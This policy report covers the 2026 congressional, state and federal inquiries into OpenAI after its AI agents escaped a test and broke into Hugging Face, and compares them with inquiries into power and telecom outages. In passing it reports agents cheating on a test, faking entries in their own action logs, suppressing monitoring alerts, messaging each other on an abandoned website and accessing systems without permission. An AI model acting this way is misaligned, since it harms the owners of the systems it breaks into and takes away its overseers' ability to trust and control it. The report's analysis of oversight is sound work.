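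- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the agreed scope.

The rule about solvable tasks matches OpenAI's finding that impossible tasks had driven much of its agents' behaviour. The rule about instructions comes from a mistake by Anthropic, which had falsely told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic could instead have told Claude not to use the internet, which would have applied whether or not the connection was open.

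In October, after the false tip and the other incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these".

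## The official inquiries into OpenAI in 2026

The outside reviewers OpenAI invited covered 18 days and did not judge the company, but US officials set their own questions. The first of these officials wrote to OpenAI ten days after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued the company in mid-November. OpenAI could legally ignore most of what the officials asked. Only California's lawsuit and the subpoenas (binding orders to hand over documents or testify) from Alabama and California clearly had legal force.

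| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal power | Questions or demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July, reported 3 August | House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity | Request | A briefing on how OpenAI secures and monitors its tests |
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states | Request, with a warning of court sanctions if records disappeared | Preserve records, halt some hacking tests, protect whistleblowers |
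| 10 August | House Democrats | Requests from the minority party | 23 questions to OpenAI, further questions to Anthropic, public hearings for the largest AI companies |
| 20 August, announced 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena under consumer-protection law | 16 requests, including the names of staff who had raised concerns |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Request | All earlier escapes, limits on the outside review, the role of the board's safety committee |
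| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chair | Request | 16 questions and internal documents, as part of an inquiry that also covered existential risk |
| September, with a subpoena on 30 September | California's attorney general | Investigation, then subpoena | The security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee | Hearing with invited witnesses | Rogue AI agents, liability, competition with China |
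| Reported 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator | No demand made public | OpenAI and other AI developers |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Lawsuit in a state court | Court orders, penalties and the surrender of profits |

### Cases that began before the break-in

OpenAI was already under investigation when its agents reached Hugging Face. On 12 June, 42 state attorneys general served it with a subpoena about ChatGPT. The subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older users, and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*. OpenAI had filed to go public days earlier (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Florida had sued on 1 June, and its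 attorney general alleged that OpenAI had misrepresented ChatGPT and that the chatbot had aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide.

These cases are about harm to ChatGPT's users and did not result from the break-in. They are easy to confuse with what followed the break-in, partly because Florida also signed the 15-state letter in August. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* lists the 42-state inquiry among the pressures on OpenAI over the break-in, although that inquiry began a month before it. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight more states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October, continuing the earlier dispute about the chatbot.

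### From one test environment to the job market

The first letter asked only for a briefing. It came from Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. The letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), raised OpenAI's failure to contain its agents and to notice them at the time. It also mentioned that safeguards that stop AI models from helping hackers can stop security staff from using the same models to investigate an attack. Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026) made the request public on 3 August.

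The 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI that same day and told it to preserve 11 kinds of record (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Four concerned the break-in. The other seven went beyond it, covering any earlier intrusion by an OpenAI model, the safety rules for every test, and any complaint about safeguards. They also asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

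The states wrote in their letter that the agents had meant to steal an answer key, but the outside reviewers rejected that explanation three weeks later. The motive probably matters little legally, since the agents broke in either way, but the letter shows how early an official document can record an account that investigators later revise.

A week after the states, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI 23 questions. Their letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), starts with the time at which the agents began the test. It then moves to matters that an engineer reconstructing the break-in would not need:

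- how often in the past year any model used inside OpenAI had gone beyond its permitted limits, and how many of these events the company had disclosed;
- whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of the risk;
- how OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, and who had decided;
- whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had better safeguards.

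The members also challenged OpenAI on its own rules. They wrote that in February 2026 the company had released a model that it rated high-risk for hacking, but without some of the safeguards its framework prescribed, on the grounds that the model could not work by itself for long. They asked what OpenAI would do now that its models plainly could work by themselves for long periods.

On the same day, 22 House members wrote to Anthropic to ask what it had changed since its own break-ins, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had found and disclosed those incidents itself 11 days earlier. Its voluntary search brought it into the inquiry, but a company that hid such incidents would have faced worse questions once they came out.

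The broadest of the August letters, from Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), called on House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. It began with the break-ins, warned that hospitals and banks could be next, and then said that AI "threatens to displace millions of American workers". Job losses have nothing to do with a badly isolated test, but the minority party can't schedule House hearings, and a dramatic incident gave these members a reason to press for hearings on AI in general.

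### What OpenAI told Congress

OpenAI answered the House Democrats on 31 August, a week after their deadline. It referred them to a conference talk, its own account of the incident, the outside review, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, all of which were already public. Casar (2026) replied two days later, calling this insufficient and listing nine matters OpenAI had left open. These included the number of times its models had reached the internet without permission, reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, and whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

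The published reports describe the attack in far more detail than a letter could, so OpenAI had some reason to point to them. But most of the nine matters concerned other incidents and the company's own decisions, which the outside reviewers' terms of reference had also excluded. By then the members had widened their inquiry beyond what the reports covered.

New findings widened the inquiry again. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been exchanging messages there for weeks. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every site the agents had used in this way and every earlier escape. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

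Blumenthal also asked about oversight at board level and about events after the break-ins. He asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the break-ins, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. He also asked why OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September after describing it as "less monitorable". The model had no part in the July break-in, but its release let him ask whether the company had learned from that incident.

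### Alabama's request for names

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had signed the 15-state letter, and six of the 16 requests in his subpoena copy it almost word for word, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Two more, neither with a time limit, cover every other incident in which an OpenAI model used someone's credentials or entered a system without permission.

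Request 8 of the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who "has raised any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing. For each person, OpenAI must give enough information to find their name, address, telephone number and email. Request 9 demands all documents about those concerns. The requests are not limited to hacking tests or to 2026, so the list would include an engineer who once told a colleague that a routine test needed better access controls.

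The names of people who raised concerns would give an investigator witnesses whom the company did not choose. If one of them warned of an escape before July and managers carried on, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the break-in was a surprise. In the 2003 blackout inquiry, notes by FirstEnergy's engineers showed that the company had known about trees near its lines.

The request is riskier for the staff. OpenAI has to compile the list itself, so its managers would have a single record of everyone who had complained. The subpoena doesn't exempt people who reported problems in confidence or promise to keep their names secret, and they have no say in whether they are listed. Someone who only wanted a test fixed could receive a call from a state investigator.

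Three weeks earlier, the states had offered staff some protection by demanding that OpenAI take no adverse action against them for "protected whistleblowing activity". The Next Web argued that the two documents work together, presumably because the state can notice retaliation more easily when it knows whom to watch. That is plausible, but the demand is not a legal guarantee, and a worry raised in an internal chat may not count as protected whistleblowing.

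Staff who learn of such a request may put fewer concerns in writing, but managers have more reason to act on a written warning if an outsider may read it later. There is no evidence yet of which effect is stronger, and it probably depends on how a company treats the people on the list.

OpenAI's treatment of three other employees gives staff some reason to be wary of speaking to outsiders. By early October it had dismissed the three, who worked on safety, for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, its outside reviewers. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Nothing public connects the dismissals with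 Alabama's list.

Marshall issued the subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). None of the 16 requests mentions consumers in Alabama, which The Next Web identified as the obvious ground for contesting them. The subpoena states no penalty for refusal. OpenAI replied publicly that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities, as KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported. OpenAI published the report two days later.

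### Existential risk and liability in the Senate

Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. On 9 September he opened an investigation with a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. He called the decision to continue testing after staff had noticed the agents' behaviour "reckless", and complained that OpenAI's report had "redacted many important details". He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with documents about the incident and the company's policies in general.

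From the start, Hawley's investigation covered both OpenAI's test and "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). To support the second part, his letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said that three researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, had that week publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. OpenAI therefore faced questions about human extinction partly because of what another company's employees had said.

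Hawley also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" That question is more for Congress and the courts than for Altman, and OpenAI did not address it publicly. The company told Kapko that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. As The Next Web pointed out, the report had already made the main facts public, so it was more useful to ask what the report left unanswered, such as who had authorised the restart of the tests.

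Altman did not answer them in person. Hawley invited him to a hearing on 30 September and he declined, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The invitation was not a subpoena, so he was free to refuse. But he had been willing to discuss the incident elsewhere. In late July he was in Washington and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, as well as lawmakers from both parties, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Private meetings leave no public transcript, whereas in Australia the chief executives of Optus and Telstra gave evidence to senators in public after their networks failed.

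The senators heard about the break-in from METR's president, Chris Painter, instead. He told them that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that attacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort to cheat. OpenAI had nobody there to explain its decisions or dispute his account.

Liability took up much of the hearing. Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection law might already apply, but that relying on them would produce "a lot of confusing case law". Criminal law is a poor fit because it often requires proof of human intent. Ohm urged senators to consider making companies pay for damage even if they were not careless (strict liability) when an AI agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. The Hugging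 Face break-in would probably not have qualified, since the damage was to a company's servers and data.

The discussion then moved further from the incident. Joni Ernst, a Republican, warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. A witness from Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attack on a Mexican water utility in which an AI system had guided the attacker. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

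### California's consumer-protection case

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened his investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and sued six weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the break-in alongside broader monitoring of the AI industry.

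California can bring this case without a special law on AI agents. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta can use the first law to turn a laboratory failure into a consumer case because OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. If OpenAI knew that this was untrue, the statements could be deceptive, even though the test never touched a customer. The nuisance claim covers people who are not OpenAI's customers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, people and organisations that use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

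The complaint presents the break-in as the foreseeable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, not as the work of "rogue" machines. It also extends the case beyond Hugging Face to intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures as evidence, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

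The most damaging figure from the investigation is Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI also announced on 30 September that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour, as Duball reported. The three numbers don't necessarily conflict, because one incident can affect several organisations and the total depends on whether losing control includes an agent opening a forbidden web page or only something as serious as taking over a server. Still, OpenAI will find it hard to explain the gap between 80 and 27 without describing the other incidents, which Bonta says it refused to do.

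The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the subpoenas. Bonta accuses it of stonewalling by handing over little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major AI company had identified. Other companies have reported similar incidents, so the complaint about being singled out is partly fair, but it does not address the claim about what OpenAI told the public.

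The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting a violation for every person who saw a misleading statement would give a far larger total. Even so, a court order on how OpenAI may test its models would probably matter more to the company than a fine.

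### The promises of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

Bonta had been negotiating with OpenAI long before the break-in. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, still controlled by its nonprofit parent. A state attorney general supervises charitable assets, so OpenAI needed Bonta not to object. After investigating for about a year and a half, he announced that OpenAI had made concessions on charitable assets and safety and had committed to staying in California (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The terms are in a *Memorandum of Understanding* dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025).

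Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, connects these promises to the break-in. Under the new structure, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops its models, and the campaign believes the committee can in effect stop a release. On the campaign's reading, the July failure was the first serious test of a safeguard that OpenAI had offered in return for approval. Blumenthal also asked about this committee.

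The lawsuit, however, relies on the competition and nuisance laws, not on a breach of the 2025 agreement. The agreement matters indirectly. Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, which could make the board's oversight part of the case. Lawyers in a deception case can also compare a promise to put safety first with what the company did. Bonta could still try to enforce the agreement separately, but suing under general consumer law lets him seek penalties and profits without proving that OpenAI broke a particular term.

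### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before the Senate hearing, several AI companies including OpenAI signed commitments with President Donald Trump to strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits. The accord is not binding, and it came more from the industry than from any of the inquiries. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated an early version before the companies' leaders met Trump, according to a Semafor report cited by Duball. He had begun the process days earlier by talking with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and with Johnson, the Speaker whom House Democrats had asked for hearings in August.

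The evidence that the break-in led to the accord is circumstantial. The timing fits, and independent audits address the main complaint about the outside review, which was that OpenAI had set the review's limits. But no published account of the drafting shows that Zuckerberg acted because of the Hugging Face break-in. Companies also had a reason to offer voluntary measures while Congress was discussing mandatory ones. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said it was in the companies' own interest for people to feel that they were building AI safely.

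The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that misses such a promise breaks no federal rule, but California's case suggests that a state could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive statement.

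### Bills in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act, written by House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, responds most directly to the incidents. It would give NIST, the US standards body, a year to publish standards for organisations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents, check what the agents do and record it in logs that nobody can alter.

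The standards would be voluntary for most companies, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Tamper-proof logs would have helped in July, when agents faked entries in the records of their own actions. The inventory would have helped less, because OpenAI knew it was running the agents but its staff did not understand what the agents were doing. The bill better suits a business that doesn't know which agents are on its network, the problem Gottheimer described.

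Other proposals give the government more power:

- Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, would have the FTC create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the top AI companies to slow or shut down models that it judged too dangerous.
- Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them, according to Senator Blumenthal's office.

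Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025, and the break-in gave them a new argument for it. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules the same week Hawley opened his investigation. Those rules included mandatory written notice when a model gets around security controls. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* judged that Congress was unlikely to pass a safety law before the November elections, and none of these bills appears to have become law since.

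### Where the cases stood in December 2026

Four months after the first letters, none of the congressional inquiries appeared to have published findings. The legally binding demands had progressed furthest, but no judge had ruled on them.

| Action | Last public step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| House cybersecurity subcommittee | Request for a briefing | No published findings |
| House Democrats | Casar's second deadline, 15 September | No sign of the hearings they wanted |
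| Alabama's subpoena | Answers due on 14 September | No lawsuit or settlement announced |
| Blumenthal's letter | Answers due on 24 September | No published findings |
| Hawley's investigation | Hearing on 30 September, answers due the next day | No published findings |
| FTC inquiry | Press reports at the end of September | No case announced |
| California's lawsuit | Filed on 16 November | Before the court in San Francisco |
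| 42-state inquiry into ChatGPT | Subpoena of 12 June | Separate from the break-in |

OpenAI also faces a private lawsuit over the same events. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued on 29 September under California's computer-access law, Liu reported. The group asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the break-in was serious. Bonta's case depends largely on what OpenAI told the public, whereas this one depends on whether a company is legally responsible for unauthorised access by its AI agents. That is close to the question Hawley put to Altman in September.

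## What the inquiries have in common and where they differ

Seven failures between 2003 and 2026 led to inquiries that went well beyond the original fault. These well-known cases are a poor guide to how often inquiries widen, because people tend to forget outages that lead only to a short technical report. For comparison, the inquiries into an AT&T outage in the United States in February 2024 and a blackout in North Macedonia in May 2025 stayed closer to the fault.

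An inquiry can widen to cover earlier incidents, management and owners, other companies, government and regulators, customers, and general policy.

| Case | Original fault | Directions of widening | What investigators demanded | Time to final report | Binding change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Lines touched trees while alarms were down | Back, across, to regulators, out | Control-room logs, phone recordings, tree-trimming budgets | 8 months | Enforceable grid standards after 3 years 10 months |
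| Rogers, 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | All six | Account of the outage, 911 figures, answers about suppliers | 24 months (summary), 28 months (full version) | Interim reporting rule after 8 months; permanent rules on hold |
| Optus, 2023 | A software upgrade triggered a safety preset in routers | Up, across, to government and regulators, down, out | Counts of failed emergency calls and welfare checks | 4 months (government review), 10 months (Senate) | Rules on towers and outage reports after 2 years |
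| Optus, 2025 | A firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls | All six | Policies on notification and welfare checks, tests before changes | 3 months (company's review), 12 months (Senate) | Legal powers for the Triple Zero Custodian after 6 weeks |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Rising voltage disconnected power stations | Back, across, to regulators, out | Fault recordings, voltage data, control-room calls | 11 months (European panel) | Panel's advice voluntary; penalty cases pending |
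| Heathrow, 2025 | A transformer caught fire | Back, up, across, out | Maintenance records, oil samples, network plans | 10 weeks (airport's review), 15 weeks (NESO) | Ofgem's case still open in March 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | AI agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face | Back, up, across, out | Agents' records, safety rules, names of staff who raised concerns | 6 weeks (company and outside reviewers); no official findings yet | None yet; California's lawsuit pending |
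| AT&T, 2024 | Staff installed misconfigured equipment | Out, as advice only | Outage reports, written answers, staff interviews | 5 months | None announced |
| North Macedonia, 2025 | High voltage disconnected transformers | Back, across | Protection and substation records, neighbours' measurements | 11 months | Tariff and licensing rules after 6 to 9 months |

Wider inquiries did not always take longer. The panel on the North Macedonia blackout kept to technical questions and took 11 months, as long as the panel on the far larger blackout in Spain and Portugal. The 2003 task force examined a much wider range of questions in eight months. In the Rogers case, 11 of the 28 months passed after the consultants had finished their report.

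Binding change did not always depend on a wide inquiry. Australia's parliament had already passed the Custodian law when the Senate ordered its inquiry into the 2025 Optus failure.

### The AT&T outage of February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. US Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the company's live network. Three minutes later, the network disconnected every device to stop the error from spreading. AT&T took almost two hours to undo the change. The phones then tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the systems that register them, so full service took at least 12 hours to return. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (2024), the failure blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to 911.

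The FCC's public safety staff reviewed AT&T's outage reports and written answers, interviewed its employees and published their findings after five months. They found several causes, "all attributable to AT&T Mobility". Nobody had checked the first employee's work, and a second employee was able to load it without approval. Neither laboratory tests nor any tests after installation had caught the error. Another part of the network lacked controls that would have contained it.

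The FCC therefore examined both the direct cause and the way AT&T managed changes, but its report contains nothing on equipment suppliers, AT&T's spending or the FCC's own supervision.

The report on the February outage doesn't mention an earlier AT&T failure. On 22 August 2023, a contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of AT&T's network during a test, and more than 400 911 calls failed in 74 minutes, according to the settlement order, the FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC* (2024). The work had not gone through the usual technical review because it was not planned maintenance. AT&T agreed to pay $950,000 and follow a three-year compliance plan, as The Star's *AT&T to pay $950,000 to resolve investigation into 911 outage* (2024) reported. The settlement came five weeks after the report on the February outage. In both cases, work reached the live network without proper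 review, and an inquiry that considered them together could have asked whether AT&T often let this happen.

The FCC's staff referred the February outage to their enforcement colleagues for possible breaches of the rules on outage reporting and 911. No penalty appears to have followed. CBS News reported a separate investigation by New York's attorney general, who does not appear to have announced a result.

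The inquiry did lead to advice for the whole industry in November 2024, when the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) listed six voluntary practices that could have prevented the outage or made it smaller, such as testing changes in a laboratory and having a plan to reverse them. All six had existed for almost a decade or longer. The agency had sent similar reminders in 2017 and, after several large outages, in 2020.

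### The North Macedonia blackout

Shortly before 5am on 18 May 2025, high voltage on North Macedonia's main power lines caused the last of its large transformers to disconnect. This cut off the lower-voltage network, to which all the country's customers are connected. The grid operator, MEPSO, restored it in less than three hours. ENTSO-E's *Incident in the power system of North Macedonia on May 18th* (2025) put the lost demand at almost 100%. By November, ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025) had put it at about 79%.

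European rules required an expert panel, as they had for Spain and Portugal three weeks earlier. Half of its 18 members came from regulators and half from grid operators and ENTSO-E. The affected operators could comment on drafts but could not be the main authors.

ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) found that MEPSO had been running its grid above the 420 kV limit for months. From mid-April, the voltage had exceeded the 440 kV limit for short periods almost every day. MEPSO had no shunt reactors to bring it down. A regional security check had predicted that the voltage would exceed the limits throughout the country's 400 kV network.

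The panel also lacked an important record. A backup power failure in April had cut MEPSO off from its control room's historical data, and neither the company nor its supplier could recover the data for 18 May. The panel only noted the loss and explained that it had instead used recordings from substations and protective devices, along with measurements from neighbouring countries. A parliamentary inquiry might have investigated the loss itself, asking who had left the system broken and why.

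The inquiry widened, but only on technical matters. Three of the panel's seven new recommendations were for all of south-east Europe, where high voltage is a shared problem. The other four, which the panel said were unrelated to the root causes, advised MEPSO to improve its emergency plans. As in Spain and Portugal, the panel assigned no liability and its advice was voluntary.

North Macedonia's energy regulator inspected the companies without waiting for the panel's final report, and it made binding changes. By February 2026 it had changed the charges for reactive power, required MEPSO to upgrade its control system and staff it properly, and made temporary generation licences harder to extend without testing.

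### What came before the widening

Five conditions stand out in the wide inquiries. Some counts depend on judgement. For example, Heathrow's 2018 warning about its power supply counts as a warning rather than an earlier incident, and the 2022 theft of Optus's customer data is excluded because it was a different kind of failure.

| Condition | Wide inquiries, out of seven | AT&T | North Macedonia |
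|---|---|---|---|
| Failed emergency calls or deaths were a main subject | 3: Rogers, Optus in 2023 and 2025 | Yes | No |
| A company or official body gave a figure or account that later needed correcting | 4: Optus in 2023 and 2025, Heathrow, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Government or emergency services learned late | 2: Rogers, Optus in 2025 | Yes | No |
| Something similar had happened before | 5: North America, Rogers, Optus in 2025, Spain and Portugal, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
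| Companies or politicians disputed who was to blame | 4: Rogers, Optus in 2025, Spain and Portugal, Heathrow | No | No |

An earlier similar incident is the most common condition, but both of the narrower cases had one too. The pattern is also partly circular, because investigators who look back are more likely to find an earlier incident.

The number of failed emergency calls does not by itself explain much about which outages lead to wider inquiries. AT&T's outage blocked about 55 times as many emergency calls as the 2025 Optus failure, yet only the Optus failure led to a Senate inquiry. One difference is that police had linked two deaths to the Optus failure, whereas the FCC's report on AT&T's outage mentions no deaths. AT&T was also late to notify the police, fire and ambulance services on FirstNet, the US network for emergency workers. It told them three hours after the outage began,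 when FirstNet's equipment was already working again.

Corrected figures often became public because of an inquiry. Optus raised its 2023 count of failed calls after the Senate had begun asking questions, and Heathrow's supplier disputed the airport's account a week after a parliamentary hearing. California announced the 80 incidents at OpenAI more than three months after the first official letters. The correction clearly came before the inquiries only in the 2025 Optus case.

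Of the five features, only disputes over blame were missing from both narrower cases. They could plausibly widen an inquiry, because investigators have to examine both sides. But three of the seven wide inquiries had no clear dispute over blame.

The type of investigator separates the wide cases from the narrow ones better. In all seven wide cases, legislators or heads of government set up or held at least one inquiry. They do not appear to have done so for AT&T or North Macedonia, which were investigated by a regulator's staff and an expert panel, respectively. A senator can ask about a parent company or a minister, but an engineer on a European panel has no mandate to do so. However, politicians tend to take up failures that have already angered the public, so the same pressure may have both drawn them in and widened the questions. Nine cases are too few to tell whether the politicians'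 involvement itself made the inquiries wider.

### How often inquiries widen

No published study appears to follow a large set of outages to see how many led to wider inquiries or reform. Incident counts show only how rare major investigations are. European grid operators reported 11,892 events for 2024, according to ENTSO-E's *ICS 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Only 30 were severe enough to require an expert panel, and all 30 were part of one blackout in the western Balkans that June. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on Balkans blackout in summer 2024* (2025) reported that it left Bosnia and Herzegovina, Albania, Montenegro and parts of Croatia without power for three hours. Thousands of minor voltage breaches in Sweden inflated the total, but severe events would be rare even without them.

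Telecoms failures are also common. National authorities in Europe reported 188 significant incidents for 2024, up from 156 the year before, according to *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025), a summary by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An operator can therefore expect most of its outages to end with a report to the regulator.

The closest evidence on whether inquiries lead to reform comes from British public inquiries, which ministers set up after disasters and scandals. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) reports that a review of 29 such inquiries since 1994 found that the authorities had adopted just 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or about a fifth. Kirkaldy (2017) reported in *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government* that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries set up since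 1990. These figures do not compare wide inquiries with narrow ones, but they suggest that an inquiry can cover many issues and still lead to little change.

### The case for and against wide inquiries

A wide inquiry can find causes that several companies share. In Canada and Australia, investigators asked why phones had stayed attached to partly working networks when their owners called for help, and their findings led to roaming agreements and new rules for every carrier. The FCC recorded much the same problem at AT&T, but its recommendations did not address it. Phones in SOS mode, which allows emergency calls without normal service, could reach 911 through another carrier's network but not through AT&T's.

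But an inquiry can follow a cause to other companies without taking up every other subject. The panel on North Macedonia traced high voltage across a region and never asked about executives, ministers or compensation. The case for a wide inquiry is strongest where the same weakness could make another operator fail, and weaker where the extra subjects have little connection with the fault, as with job losses in the letters about OpenAI.

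Opponents point to delay and cost. McKee and colleagues found that the average British public inquiry cost £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 and £69.4 million over the following ten years. They blame much of the problem on ministers promising too much at the start without deciding what the inquiry is for. They want ministers to choose a main purpose, such as learning lessons, changing policy or establishing the truth for victims. The European grid panels deal with delay by publishing the facts after about six months and the causes and recommendations later, so other operators can act on the facts while the experts continue to argue about causes.

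Opponents also argue that blame gets in the way of learning. An inquiry that looks for culprits may stop once it finds a careless engineer, as critics said of the Schott review at Optus. Others reply that people who were harmed want someone to answer for it. McKee and colleagues found that campaigners often demand a public inquiry because earlier investigations held nobody to account. Leaving blame out of one inquiry may therefore just move it to another. In Spain, the European panel refused to judge anyone, while parliament and the energy regulator held their own inquiries into responsibility.

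People may also speak less freely when an inquiry could lead to penalties, which may be why some Spanish companies were slow to give the European panel their data. One answer is to compel cooperation, as a British bill known as the Hillsborough Law would do for public bodies and officials, with possible criminal sanctions. The bill was still going through parliament in December 2025. Compulsion works better for getting documents than opinions, because a witness can testify as ordered without volunteering anything.

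### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

Aviation separates accident investigation from liability. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration write and enforce the rules, while separate agencies such as the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. US law also bars the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and regulators can still punish an airline, but they have to make their own case.

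*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, recommends the same separation for AI. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The paper builds on a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add two features of aviation to the EU's AI Act: liability protection for people who report incidents, and independent investigators.

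Such investigators could fill a gap in the present law. The AI Act requires the supplier of an AI system to investigate after a serious incident, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require the supplier to report the result. A company could therefore find the cause of a failure that also threatened its competitors' systems and not tell anyone.

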